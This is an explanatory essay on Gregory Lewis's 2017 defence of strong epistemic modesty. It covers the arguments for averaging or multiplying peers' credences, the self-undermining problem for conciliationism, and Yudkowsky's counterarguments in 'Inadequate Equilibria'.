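# Gregory Lewis's "In Defence of Epistemic Modesty" and the Case for Deferring to Experts

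## What Lewis claims, and when he says not to defer

Epistemic modesty is the practice of forming beliefs by considering how reliable you are compared with other people who have a view, as well as weighing the arguments yourself. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, which Gregory Lewis published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 October 2017, defends an unusually strong form of it, in which your own opinion should count as one vote among many on nearly every question. Lewis, a doctor who works on catastrophic biological risks, aimed the essay at effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and at the overlapping community of "rationalists" around the website LessWrong. He thought both groups were far too ready to overrule specialists.

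Lewis's essay came out while Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was releasing *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book about when an individual can expect to do better than experts and institutions. According to MIRI's *November 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the chapters were going online in stages ahead of full publication on 16 November. The monthly listing of the EA Forum (2017) dates the opening chapter, in which Yudkowsky promises to refute what he calls modesty, to 22:02 UTC on 28 October and Lewis's essay to 19:15 the next day. The essay is too long to have been written as a reply in those twenty-one hours, and Lewis thanks ten people for discussing or criticising it. He wrote it because of the overconfidence he had seen around him, and posted it when he did because at least one reader had urged him to do so while the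 chapters were appearing.

### The thesis

Lewis begins with an example in which your mother is sure that Google's shares are about to crash and plans to short them tomorrow, that is, to bet that the price will fall. Suppose her credence in a crash, meaning how probable she thinks it is on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.9. You could argue with her about Google's business, or you could give reasons for doubt that have nothing to do with Google. She would be betting against hedge funds with better data, training and computers. Most people who day-trade make little money, even if you hear more about the winners, and the whole family thinks her plan is a terrible idea.

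On this question, the relatives are her epistemic peers, people as likely as she is to be right. The hedge funds' analysts are her epistemic superiors, people more likely to be right. Professional traders in general form the expert class, the group whose opinion is the best available guide. Object-level reasons are facts about Google's business rather than facts about who believes what. Philosophers usually define a peer more strictly. In *Disagreement*, Feldman and Warfield (2010) describe peers who share all their evidence and are equally good at interpreting it, and they concede that real people rarely if ever match this closely. Lewis needs the looser sense because he wants a policy for ordinary life.

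Lewis argues that in virtually all cases, your credence should be "dominated by the balance of credences" among your epistemic peers and superiors. Your own conviction should count for no more in that balance than any one other peer's. This goes further than paying some attention to other people's opinions, which almost anybody would agree to do. His main reason is that errors people make separately tend to cancel when you average their opinions.

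Lewis's thesis concerns what you finally believe, not how the evidence looks to you. He separates "credence by my lights" from credence all things considered. You can study a question, arrive at 0.8, and keep arguing for 0.8, but still believe 0.6 once you have taken everyone else's views into account. In the comments under *In defence of epistemic modesty*, a reader suggested "impression" as a handier name for credence by my lights, and Lewis liked it.

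Lewis also divides modesty into a claim in theory, that facts about who believes what should move your credence, and a claim in practice, that you should use such facts when you make up your mind. Someone could accept the first and reject the second on the grounds that real people cannot tell who their peers are, or whether ten agreeing experts reached their view independently. Lewis asserts the strong form of both claims and expects most of the disagreement to be about the practical one.

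Weaker forms of modesty are easier to accept. If you are sure the bins go out on Thursday but see on Tuesday that all your neighbours have put theirs out, Lewis thinks hardly anyone could deny that you have a reason for doubt. Nick Beckstead's *Common sense as a prior* goes a good deal further than this, but not as far as Lewis. Beckstead advises believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. He calls their pooled standards of reasoning elite common sense, and suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League-level education as a rough guide to who belongs. Their opinion is a prior, the starting point before you add what you know yourself. You may end up disagreeing with them if you think they would change their minds after seeing what you have seen, and you can find out by trying to persuade them.

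Lewis and Beckstead treat new evidence similarly, because Lewis too would have you forecast how experts would react to it. But Lewis starts with the specialists, while Beckstead lets a broad elite decide how far to trust them. He expects that elite to follow physicists on physics, defer partly to economists, and give philosophers less weight than economists. Beckstead also holds his advice less firmly than Lewis does. He offers it as rough guidelines, and suspects *Common sense as a prior* is weakest where ignoring conventional opinion has a large upside and little downside, and where you will soon learn whether you were right.

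For everyday use, Lewis reduces his view to a working rule. A person should find the plausible expert class for a question and believe the answer its members converge on, whatever that person thinks of the arguments. If the experts do not converge, the person should have little confidence in any answer. On the minimum wage, the expert class is economists, and Lewis cites a poll of 38 of them in the United States who split about evenly on whether it would reduce employment for low-skilled workers. Someone following the rule would hold no firm view on that point, even if a textbook argument looked decisive to them.

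The rule assumes that you can identify your peers. One commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* pointed out that the claim that peers deserve equal weight is separate from the claim that most people have identifiable peers and superiors on practical questions. Somebody who accepted only the first claim could ignore everyone else by deciding that he had no peers, or by deciding case by case that the people who reject his view do so for bad reasons and so are not his peers on that subject. Lewis replied that you should not use the disputed question to judge who your peers are, because you would then conclude that everyone who disagrees with you is an idiot. His example was a crackpot with a mistaken theory about the sizes of infinite sets, who concludes that mathematicians are fools because they disagree with him.

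The commenter then suggested that if an equally intelligent person denies an obvious truth, such as that *a* implies *a*, you may trust her judgment less. Lewis agreed that there is some evidence against her, but said it came from everybody else's tacit agreement that *a* implies *a*, not from her disagreement with you alone. This distinction is consistent, and it matters because without it anyone could satisfy the thesis while changing no beliefs.

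### Where Lewis does not defer

Some beliefs are too trivial for the rule to affect. If you believe that your desk is yellow, there is normally nobody else whose opinion you could consult, so yours is the only one to weigh.

Personal tastes and circumstances work a little differently, because other people may well have opinions about them. Lewis imagines Adam, who works best to Bach, and Beatrice, who works best to Beethoven. They would gain nothing by compromising on Mozart, because Adam knows better than Beatrice what helps him work, and she knows better than he does what helps her. Similarly, Lewis would believe a person who reports that a diet eased their back pain, but not their further claim that doctors know nothing about backs.

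This exception may reach further than Lewis takes it. A later commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* observed that expert advice often contains an unstated preference. The British guideline of 14 units of alcohol a week, for example, reflects a trade-off between health and pleasure that experts made for the drinker. Someone who enjoys drinking more than most people do could accept every medical fact behind the guideline and still drink more. Another reader made a similar point about economists, who know what a policy will do but have no special authority on whether its effects are good. These points don't damage the thesis, but they mean that before deferring you have to separate the factual part of a recommendation from the value judgments, which takes some understanding of the subject.

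Lewis also considers questions that nobody else has studied. He once estimated how many disability-adjusted life years (DALYs, or years of healthy life lost to illness or death) a doctor averts over a career. He says he may be the world's leading expert on this question because nobody else has worked on it. He describes his own field, global catastrophic biological risk, as so little studied that it has no settled framework yet. He thinks such topics are a very small minority of those he has views on.

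Even here Lewis looks for outside checks on his own judgement. He turns to experts on related questions, and is reassured that his low figure for doctors fits the consensus that medical practice played only a minor part in improving human health. He also asks whether he would expect many people at least as reasonable as he is to agree with him if they considered the question. He doubts they would agree with his DALY estimate, because an expert could probably have done the statistics better and sensible people are often sceptical of such methods when others use them. He is therefore less confident in the estimate than his own reading of the evidence would suggest.

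Imagining a crowd can remind Lewis of what he already knows about how similar work tends to fare with critical readers, which is easy to forget when the work is your own. It gives him no new information about doctors. He therefore has a sound reason to widen the error bars, but this doesn't help him decide whether the true figure is higher or lower than his.

These cases are all consistent with the thesis. Under a rule of following peers and superiors, you use your own judgment when you have no peers or superiors, or when you are the superior.

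### Should a modest person believe in modesty?

The last exemption is real. If you accept strong modesty and ask whether it is correct, the obvious people to consult are epistemologists. Many of them discuss the equal weight view, on which peers who disagree should give each other's opinions the same weight as their own. This is one of several "conciliatory" views, on which you should move at least some way towards a peer who disagrees. On "steadfast" views, you may stay where you are. Lewis admits that only a minority of epistemologists, and of his more intelligent friends, hold conciliatory views like his. *More hope for conciliationism*, a recent paper on the debate, describes the attention such views have received as "largely negative". Deferring to epistemologists would therefore apparently mean giving up modesty.

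An invented example shows how this can leave you without a stable opinion. Suppose you are certain that the equal weight view is true. Of ten philosophers as able as you, two are also certain that it is true and eight are certain that it is false. Averaging all eleven opinions, including your own, lowers your confidence to 3/11, or about 0.27. But you averaged them because of the equal weight view, which you now think is probably false. If you therefore undo the adjustment, you are certain of the view again and have to adjust again.

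Blessenohl (2015), in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, distinguishes two problems here. The first is that you cannot reasonably believe a view at present because too many able people reject it, even though it might be true. The second is that anyone who follows the view ends up with contradictory instructions, which is a fault in the view itself. Lewis answers the first, milder problem in a footnote, saying that the objection bears on whether you should believe in modesty but leaves open whether modesty is right.

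His main replies vary in strength. He suggests that the critics may be arguing that you are entitled to stand firm against a peer, not that you will be more accurate if you do. Feldman and Warfield's introduction supports this reading, since it frames the central questions in terms of what is reasonable, justified or permitted. But *More hope for conciliationism* lists the complaint that conciliation requires people to ignore evidence, which is clearly a complaint about accuracy. Lewis himself acknowledges another problem, that a modest person should be modest about whether accuracy is all that matters.

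He then argues that other respectable views also run into trouble when applied to themselves. Theories of moral uncertainty, which tell you to weigh rival ethical theories by their plausibility, have this problem when you apply them to the question of how to handle moral uncertainty. Bayesian accounts of belief go wrong, he says, if you assign a credence to Bayesianism. Milder conciliatory views have the problem too, because when you notice that most people are steadfast, you become a bit less conciliatory, must then apply your revised view to the same disagreement, and may never settle. Only complete steadfastness escapes, and on that view your neighbours' bins give you no reason even to check what day it is. Feldman and Warfield report that nobody defends the view that you can always safely ignore a peer. Lewis's reply shows that the difficulty is widely shared and that abandoning strong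 modesty for a moderate version does not remove it, but it does not show that the difficulty is small.

The remaining option is to exempt the theory from itself: "Be modest, save for meta-epistemic norms about modesty itself". Lewis calls this inelegant. The philosopher Adam Elga, who had defended the equal weight view, had already reached a similar position in *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2007). He concluded that conciliatory views "stand refuted" if they apply to every subject, but that a partly conciliatory view survives, in which you move towards the other person's view on many subjects but not on disagreement itself.

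Lewis mostly apologizes for the exemption, but Elga argues for it. A complete set of rules for responding to evidence will give inconsistent advice in some situations if any possible evidence would lead a person following the rules to conclude that they are wrong. A usable set of rules must therefore never lead to that conclusion. Rules about disagreement are part of the set, so a conciliatory rule must make an exception for disputes about conciliation. In the version published in 2010, Elga compares this to a consumer magazine that rates toasters, cars and consumer magazines, and always ranks itself first. When a reader complains that the exception is ad hoc, the editors reply that to recommend a toaster is to offer the recommendation as a good one, and they cannot do that while also claiming that contrary recommendations are superior.

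Clayton Littlejohn, another philosopher, doubts that the comparison holds. You can suspend judgement both about disputed questions and about whether conciliation is correct. That would suit a person who defers out of habit, but it is of little use to Lewis, who wants to give people a reason to start deferring.

Blessenohl accepts for the sake of argument that Elga has justified standing firm in disputes about disagreement, but still calls it arbitrary to exempt them from deference. The usual arguments for deferring to peers seem to apply to those disputes too. Anyone who refuses to defer in them has admitted that the arguments lead to a wrong answer in at least one case, and needs to explain why anybody should trust the arguments in other cases.

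John Pittard has offered a defence, which Blessenohl sets out through two characters. Alice believes in conciliation and Bob, her peer, rejects it. If Alice lowers her credence in it because Bob disagrees, she defers to his conclusion but reasons from the principle he rejects. If she keeps her credence the same, she ignores his conclusion but avoids relying on a premise he disputes. Either way she defers to him in one respect and not in another, so a commitment to deference gives her no reason to change her credence. Blessenohl gives two replies. First, the standard case for conciliation is that a peer's disagreement is evidence that you have made a mistake, and this doesn't support a duty to avoid premises your peer disputes. Second, the defence works only if Bob rejects conciliation outright. If he merely doubts it, Alice must still lower her confidence, and the inconsistency returns.

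Pittard's defence fits Lewis particularly badly because it treats deference as a kind of respect owed to other thinkers, while Lewis recommends deference because he expects it to bring beliefs closer to the truth. An outsider who had to bet on either Lewis or an equally able philosopher who rejects strong modesty would have no reason to pick Lewis. The exemption is principled in that any workable rule needs one like it, but a stubborn person's rule needs one just as much, so Elga's argument gives no reason to choose one rule over the other. Within Lewis's own view the exemption is ad hoc, because nothing in his reasons for deferring sets the question of whether to be modest apart from other questions. He comes close to saying so when he allows that a proper solution might rule out his version in favour of something intermediate. Yet he asks readers to accept strong modesty on the strength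 of arguments that most specialists reject, which he would tell them not to do on almost any other subject.

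## Why averaging opinions should beat trusting your own

### The oak tree

Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* first argues for strong modesty with an example of two people looking at a tree. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees, and they have shared every consideration they have in mind. Adam still has a credence of 0.8 that the tree is an oak, and Beatrice has a credence of 0.4. Oliver, who knows nothing about the tree except these two numbers, has no reason to favour either person, so he says 0.6.

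You can check Oliver's answer by squaring the difference between each credence and the truth, which is 1 if the tree is an oak and 0 if it isn't. A smaller square means a more accurate credence.

| | Adam (0.8) | Beatrice (0.4) | Average of their two scores | Oliver (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Not an oak | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Oliver beats Adam and Beatrice's average score by 0.04 either way. The gap always equals the square of half the distance between the two credences, so he would beat the average score of any pair who disagree. Lewis imagines the same argument over ten thousand trees. If Adam and Beatrice score equally well over the whole run, Oliver beats both, and his even split also beats any other fixed split, such as 70% Adam and 30% Beatrice.

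This does not prove that splitting the difference is the best rule. Suppose that when one of them says 0.8 and the other 0.4, the tree turns out to be an oak 73% of the time. Oliver would then do better to say 0.73, or even to copy whoever named the higher number, since 0.8 is closer to 0.73 than the average, 0.6, is. Copying the higher number favours neither Adam nor Beatrice as a person, so it is compatible with their being peers.

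Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do whatever Oliver does. Each can see that "she's not getting it" and "I'm not getting it" are equally likely explanations of the disagreement, and the right credence on shared information can't depend on which person you are. Adam may be overestimating the chance that a tree is an oak without knowing it, in which case Beatrice would do better to ignore him, but neither of them can tell. *Epistemic modesty*, a blog post drafted before its writer saw Lewis's essay, makes the same argument about peers with credences of 80% and 20%, who should both move to 50%.

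The symmetry shows that Adam and Beatrice should end up with the same credence, but not which one. Nor does Lewis's remark that Oliver could profit from their disagreement. Oliver could charge Adam 79p for a ticket that pays £1 if the tree is an oak, buy an identical ticket from Beatrice for 41p, and keep 38p whatever the tree is. Any shared credence, including 0.73, would end his profit.

Lewis argues that averaging already uses what Adam knows about leaves, because his 0.8 summarises everything he noticed. If Adam moves to 0.6 and then back up to 0.7 because the leaves still look right to him, he counts the leaves twice and gives his own opinion three times the weight of Beatrice's. This is correct, but a single number doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Someone who has never seen the tree and someone who has found strong evidence on both sides might both say 0.5.

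### Crowds, clocks and fallen observers

Averaging helps more as the number of people grows. Lewis's example is a crowd guessing how many skittles are in a jar. If the guesses scatter independently around the true number, the typical error of their average is one person's typical error divided by the square root of the number of guesses. If one person is typically off by 100 skittles, the average of ten guesses is off by about 32, and the average of a hundred by 10. Lewis expects credences to behave similarly.

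People who read the same books or took the same course tend to make the same mistakes, however. Let *s* be the typical size of one person's error (its standard deviation) and *r* the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average of *n* guesses, meaning the square of its typical error, is then

s² (r + (1 − r)/n).

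Adding people shrinks only the second term. At *r* = 0.25, the average of a hundred people's guesses is typically wrong by 51 skittles instead of 10, which is still about half of one person's error. Ten people would get the error down to 57, and no crowd could get it below 50.

Even so, the average of a group of equals is never worse on this measure than a typical member, so correlation weakens the case for averaging without reversing it. Correlation is a stronger objection to giving every peer an equal vote. Suppose you are exactly as reliable as each of those hundred people, but your errors are unrelated to theirs. The most accurate weighted average gives your guess about 20% of the weight, while an equal vote would give it 1%. Anyone else whose errors were equally independent would deserve the same extra weight, so this doesn't justify favouring yourself.

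Lewis accepts that independence matters. He gives little weight to the fact that most people believe in God because, unlike the skittle-guessers, they don't arrive at their belief independently. In a footnote he admits that adjustments like this offer "plenty of fudge factors", which someone could use to get the answer they already wanted.

When the other person knows more than you do, Lewis compares your brain to a sundial and theirs to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, the sundial adds practically nothing, so both of you should conclude that the expert is right. Most experts have a smaller advantage. If an expert's typical error is half yours and your errors are unrelated, the best weighted average gives your opinion a fifth of the weight, and including it cuts the expert's typical error by about a tenth. Lewis allows for this in another footnote, where he says that even the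 world's leading authority should defer a little to lesser experts.

Lewis sums up his reasons with a story. Ideal observers, who have all the relevant knowledge and perfect judgement, agree on the correct credence in some claim. Overnight, each loses some information or reasoning ability and picks up some biases. They wake up disagreeing, and nobody remembers their old credence. If they are all similarly impaired and their views are evenly scattered, their best guess at the old credence is the middle of their current ones. If one group has an obvious bias, they can correct for it before taking the middle. And if the less impaired observers tend to have higher credences, they should extrapolate that trend to estimate what an unimpaired observer would think.

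The last step goes beyond averaging, because if the worst-affected observers say 0.6, the middling ones 0.7 and the best 0.8, the trend points to a figure above 0.8, which none of them believes. The story also assumes that everyone started from the truth and that the damage pushed them in no particular direction, apart from biases they can detect, but real people who disagree may never have been close to the truth.

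### Averaging against multiplying

Lewis concedes in his footnotes that plain averaging "doesn't quite work" as a rule for peers, and he gives an example from the computer scientist Hal Finney. Somebody flips two coins, and both land heads. You see only the first coin, another person sees only the second, and you each estimate the probability that both are heads. You both say 1/2, so the average is also 1/2. But if the other person had seen tails, she would have said 0, so you know she saw heads. She can infer the same about you, so you should both move to 1.

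Lewis calls such cases "degenerate", because people can rarely infer exactly what someone saw from the probability that person gives. Averaging also goes wrong in more ordinary cases. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) discusses a doctor who is 97% confident in a dosage and asks an equally qualified colleague to check it independently, and the colleague is 96% confident. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, even though the colleague's independent check supports the dosage.

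Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying odds instead. The first doctor's odds are about 32 to 1 and the second's are 24 to 1, so together they reach about 768 to 1, a credence above 0.998. For Adam and Beatrice, 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1 and 0.4 is odds of 2 to 3. The product is 8 to 3, which is a credence of 8/11, or about 0.73. In general, two people with credences *p* and *q* should both move to

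pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

The result can exceed both starting credences because two people who reached the same view from different evidence have more evidence between them than either has alone. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) makes the same point. It builds on a proof that, for opinions about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to yours.

The rule gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem under particular assumptions. For example, the two agree if the probability of your peer reporting a credence *q* is proportional to *q* when the claim is true and to 1 − *q* when it is false, and if your evidence and theirs are independent given whether the claim is true. A peer who reports 0.5 then gives you no reason to change your credence. The order in which you meet people doesn't matter either, whereas it does if you average as you go. Someone at 0.3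 who averages first with a peer at 0.5 and then with one at 0.8 ends at 0.6, but would end at 0.525 if they met the two in the opposite order.

If the assumptions fail, the answer may change a great deal. Suppose Adam and Beatrice had examined the tree separately, and both knew that only a fifth of the trees in the wood were oaks. Beatrice's 0.4 would then be evidence *for* an oak, since what she saw had doubled her credence from 0.2. Easwaran and colleagues give a correction for shared background knowledge, which here gives 0.91. If four-fifths of the trees were oaks, the same two credences would give 0.4. The correction still gives the wrong answer for Finney's coins, 3/4. The two people's observations are not independent in the required sense, because if the coins are not both heads, one person's seeing heads guarantees that the other saw tails.

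In Lewis's version, Adam and Beatrice have already shared their evidence, so multiplying their odds directly risks counting it twice. Easwaran and colleagues suggest that people in this position should instead multiply their odds on what the evidence supports. Suppose Adam and Beatrice agree that their evidence justifies a credence of either 0.9 or 0.3. Adam's 0.8 means he is five-sixths confident that it justifies 0.9, while Beatrice's 0.4 means she is one-sixth confident. Their odds cancel, and both end at 0.6, as Lewis says. But it may be more realistic to assume that a competent botanist could tell for certain from the same leaves and bark. The two possible credences are then 1 and 0, and the answer goes back to 0.73.

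Jehle and Fitelson (2009) had already complained that defenders of the equal weight view gave no precise rule for changing your credence. Lewis offers what he calls a "promissory note" that a better rule will have "effectively the same results" as splitting the difference. That is defensible in the oak tree example but wrong in the doctors example. His central claim holds up better, because multiplying odds takes no account of which credence is yours, and Easwaran and colleagues regard this impartiality as the essence of giving peers equal weight. But Lewis can no longer be sure that a modest person will end up somewhere in the middle.

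Multiplying odds is also riskier than averaging when people have influenced each other. Suppose you are at 0.8 and two peers have independently reached 0.6. Multiplying all three odds takes you to 0.9. But if the peers confer before you meet them, each will have moved to 0.69, and multiplying then takes you to 0.95, the same result as adding four independent opinions of 0.6 to your own. A hundred people repeating one person's 0.6 would make you practically certain, while averaging would at least keep you at or below 0.8. Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving dependent opinions less weight, but leave open whether any simple formula does this in general.

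### What deference does to the group

Lewis gives an example of opinions that are no longer independent. Beatrice follows his advice and moves from 0.4 to 0.6, while Adam stays at 0.8. Charlie then looks at the tree, estimates 0.4 himself, and averages that with the two views he hears. He gets (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3, or 0.60. If Beatrice had told him her original view, he would have got (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.53. Because Beatrice's 0.6 already includes Adam's view, Charlie's average counts Adam's opinion one and a half times and Beatrice's only half.

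The problem gets worse as more people join. Suppose a fourth person also thinks 0.4 and averages this with the 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 she hears. She announces 0.6 as well, and so does everyone after her who starts at 0.4 and averages in the same way. By the hundredth person, 99 people out of 100 are saying 0.6, although each of them privately thought 0.4 and the average of the original views is 0.404. An outsider would see a near-unanimous group and not know that one stubborn man had produced the agreement.

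Lewis's remedy is to report your impression and act on your all-things-considered belief. Beatrice should say that her impression of the tree is 0.4 but that she believes 0.6. Others had seen the need for this distinction well before 2017. *Independent impression*, an EA Forum reference entry, traces it to a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, in which Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for an impression. Finney (2008) took up the complaint in *Naming beliefs* and suggested that impressions are arguably more useful to know than final beliefs, even for people who follow the majority. *Share Impressions Before Credences* recommends sharing impressions first in discussions, because updating before you speak can bias the discussion.

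Claire Zabel, a commenter on Lewis's essay, thought he had given double counting too little emphasis. She wanted people to state both their own impression and their all-things-considered belief, or just the impression if they state only one. She worried that calls for modesty would lose this nuance as they spread and push people into stating only the all-things-considered belief, which is the one that causes double counting. She had rarely seen anyone outside the effective altruist and rationalist communities make the distinction. Lewis agreed that this was a risk but thought the harm small for now, because most people defer too little and usually apply modesty to large groups of experts. But copied opinions are hardest to detect in large groups, which weakens his reply.

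Reporting impressions helps a group only if some of its members have formed them. If everyone defers, nobody needs to study trees, and the group stops learning. Lewis raises this objection and, in a footnote, compares the problem to index funds, whose investors rely on other people to work out what shares are worth. He answers that you can spend years developing a theory you think is probably false. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks that as a "worker ant" he should reach his own conclusions about economic models, but that if he were made dictator he should carry out the consensus policy.

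A researcher can coherently pursue an idea they expect to fail. If twenty researchers each pursue a different idea with a 5% chance of being right, and the ideas succeed or fail independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, even though each researcher should expect their own idea to fail. Lewis allows that most people may be unable to devote their lives to a view they expect to fail, and that great discoveries may need overconfident people. If so, he would treat the overconfidence as a drawback for the community to moderate. But then the most modest community would not be the one that learns fastest, and modest people would depend on discoveries made by people who ignored the advice to be modest.

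### How much people defer in experiments

How worrying this is depends on how much people already defer. *Social information use and social information waste* (Morin, Jacquet and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which adults could combine their own information with other people's. It lists 45 studies in which participants gave other people's information too little weight and four in which they gave it too much.

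In the most common kind of experiment, a participant estimates something like the height of Mount Everest, sees another participant's estimate, and may then revise their own. Moving halfway is the sensible policy unless there is reason to think one of them knows more. The review lists 40 such experiments from 17 publications, and in every one the participants moved less than halfway in at least one condition, usually the baseline. Paying people for accuracy reduces this tendency but does not remove it. Experimenters have also found it in Japan and China, so it is not limited to Western individualists.

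Some of the studies bear directly on Lewis's claim that your credence already reflects your reasons. Participants gave too much weight even to estimates that the experimenters had falsely told them were their own. They had no reasons for these estimates, so they could not defend favouring them by saying they knew how they had arrived at them.

The matter is less settled than the ratio of 45 to four makes it look. Morin and colleagues say their review is "no quantitative proof", and for some tasks they left out studies that might have shown the effect but didn't report on it. In experiments where participants had to ask for other people's information, they tended to ask for too much of it. The right amount of deference is also hard to define in some tasks, because it depends on how sensibly the previous participants behaved.

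Giving other people's guesses too little weight does much more harm when there are many of them. If two equally good guessers are each typically wrong by 100 skittles and their errors are independent, moving halfway towards the other's guess cuts the error to 71, and moving only 30% of the way cuts it to 76. With 99 other independent guesses available, someone who moves 30% of the way towards their average is still wrong by about 70, while giving every guess equal weight would cut the error to 10.

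The review also makes a society of pure free-riders seem unlikely. In many evolutionary models, copying benefits the copier only while copiers are rare, so a population should settle into a mixture of people who investigate and people who copy. Morin and colleagues find fewer copiers than these models predict, and note that people who rely too much on their own information may help the group by adding to its first-hand knowledge. Their evidence supports Lewis's belief that people defer too little, but mostly for cases where the other person is a stranger from the same pool of participants. In those cases the experimenters have already decided who counts as a peer, whereas people outside the laboratory have to judge this for themselves.

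## Can an outsider tell when the experts are wrong?

### Excuses for dissent

Lewis argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that the reasons people give for overruling experts rarely justify the confidence they draw from them. People usually say that they have studied the subject, have found a decisive argument, know why the experts are biased, or have evidence the experts lack, and seldom that they are simply cleverer.

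Someone might know that macroeconomists disagree but still feel sure of neo-Keynesian economics after months of careful reading. An outsider who sees many economists with years of training split into rival camps would barely change their mind if a person with a few months' study joined one. Lewis says you should react the same way when that person is you. Being a professional doesn't help much either, because your colleagues are professionals too.

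An argument that seems decisive is also a poor reason to overrule the experts if they already know it. Introductory economics courses teach that a firm will dismiss a worker whose labour is worth less to it than the legal minimum, leaving both worse off. This seems to settle the case against a minimum wage. Yet the economists in Lewis's poll, though split over the effect on low-skilled jobs, leaned in favour of the minimum wage overall. They have all heard the introductory argument, so Lewis infers that they know something else. Some of them presumably accept that jobs will be lost and support the policy anyway, so the poll casts less doubt on the argument about jobs than he suggests. It still shows that the argument doesn't settle whether to have a minimum wage.

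When someone dismisses expert opinion as biased, Lewis asks, "How are you better?" Economists may have a poor record of prediction, but that supports trusting your own judgement over theirs only if your record is better. Ideology may distort their judgement, but it distorts amateurs' judgement too, and the economists still know more. Even a bias that affects only the experts may be too small to cancel their advantages. A drug company wants favourable trial results, for example, but it gets them more easily if the drug works. Even if you could show that professional philosophers were hopeless on consciousness, you would still have to account for the intelligent people outside universities who have thought hard about it and may disagree with you. Lewis adds that most crackpots can also explain why the mainstream rejects them, so having such an explanation does not distinguish you from them.

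New evidence is a better reason for dissent, since someone has to be the first to find it. But the experts may already know about it and think it too weak to mention. Lewis advises predicting how they would react to your evidence, allowing for your fondness for your own ideas, and then showing it to them. He also passes on Pablo Stafforini's suggestion that a contrarian and a sceptic could hire an expert to read the contrarian's work. The sceptic pays the fee if the expert is persuaded, and otherwise the contrarian does.

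### Institutions with bad incentives

That bet is fair only if good arguments persuade experts. Yudkowsky argues in *Inadequate Equilibria* that some institutions give people little reason to change their minds, and that an outsider can often tell which ones.

Yudkowsky starts with the stock market, where he defers completely. Anyone who spots a mispriced share can make money by trading it, and the trade helps correct the price, so an amateur shouldn't expect to find errors that thousands of well-paid professionals have missed. He didn't defer to the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and nobody outside the bank could fix the policy or profit from knowing that it was wrong. The bank might still have been right, but its authority was only weak evidence of that, and an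 ordinary amount of economic argument could outweigh it.

Yudkowsky followed economists who wrote blogs, such as Scott Sumner, because he had seen their predictions come true and their reasoning made sense to him. He didn't claim to have worked out the right policy himself. He compares choosing whom to follow to picking the likely winner among four runners in a fifty-kilometre race, which is much easier than winning it. He also warns against inventing failures. Some parents drove for hours every month to fetch a safer treatment from another state, which is hard to reconcile with the cynical theory that American hospitals let babies die of liver damage because parents don't really care about newborns.

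The Japanese example is weaker than Yudkowsky made it look. In 2013 the Bank of Japan, under a new governor, began creating money on a huge scale. Yudkowsky reported that the economy then grew by 2.3% after inflation, and that it had been shrinking before. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* replies that output had not been falling before 2013, except in the Great Recession, and that the official figures show no clear change of trend afterwards. Sumner answered that the working-age population was growing much more slowly by then, so steady growth could still be a sign of success. In an early assessment, the economists Hausman and Wieland estimated that the new government's policies stopped prices from falling in 2013 and added between 0.9 and 1.7 percentage points to growth, which had averaged only 0.8% a year over the previous two decades. The bank had probably been too cautious,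 but the size of its mistake is uncertain because those policies included public spending and structural reforms as well as new money.

Another reason Lewis calls this a poor test of modesty is that Yudkowsky got the argument from a recognised authority. A modest person could also have sided with economists who had a better record than the bank.

Yudkowsky's other main example is how he treated his wife's severe winter depression. Lightboxes had not relieved it, but a stay in Chile had. He could find no published test of much brighter indoor lighting, so he spent about $600 and put up 130 LED bulbs. Her symptoms mostly disappeared that winter. Lewis gives this little weight because it concerns one patient. Trying the bulbs also didn't require Yudkowsky to think he knew better than doctors. If relief was worth many thousands of dollars to the couple, a 10% chance of it justified buying them.

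Lewis accepts that expertise can be patchy. Public health experts know a great deal about smoking but usually much less about nicotine on its own. He also accepts that you can sometimes identify a biased group, but he doubts that excluding it will give you a confident answer. Philosophers who believe in God are much more likely to reject compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if earlier causes determine everything we do. An atheist might therefore exclude them, but the remaining philosophers would still be far from unanimous.

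### Rule M and belief in God

Suppose you answer "How are you better?" by saying you have studied common errors of reasoning and practised avoiding them. A defender of modesty may reply that a crackpot would also claim to have a good method. Yudkowsky thinks this reply depends on a principle he calls Rule M, for modesty. Under this rule, you put everyone who believes their way of thinking is better than average into one class, whether they rely on scripture or probability theory, and estimate how often they are wrong on average. You must then take that average as your own error rate and ignore whatever sets you apart from the others.

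Yudkowsky objects that the same rule would make you doubt that you are awake. People who are dreaming often think they are awake. If a third of the moments in which people think they are awake occur in dreams, Rule M puts the probability that you are dreaming now at one third, however clear and detailed your surroundings are. He answers that people who are awake can tell that they are awake, although dreamers may be unable to tell that they are dreaming. In his view, a good reasoner uses all the available evidence, even if someone in a worse position would misread it.

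This is a good argument against Rule M, but Lewis doesn't hold Rule M. He counts intelligence, knowledge and past accuracy when he compares people, and only refuses to give a view extra weight because it is his own. The remaining dispute is about how much weight the details deserve. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people who reject an expert consensus are right, and that 60% of those who are right have trained themselves to reason well, compared with 20% of those who are wrong. Then 6 trained people are right and 18 are wrong, so a trained dissenter has a 25% chance of being right. Yudkowsky is correct that ignoring the training would be a mistake, but the trained dissenter should still side with the experts. For even odds, the training would have to be nine times as common among those who are right as among those who are wrong. Being awake may well feel different enough from dreaming to provide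 evidence that strong, but the feeling of having seen through an expert's argument doesn't, because people also have it when they are wrong.

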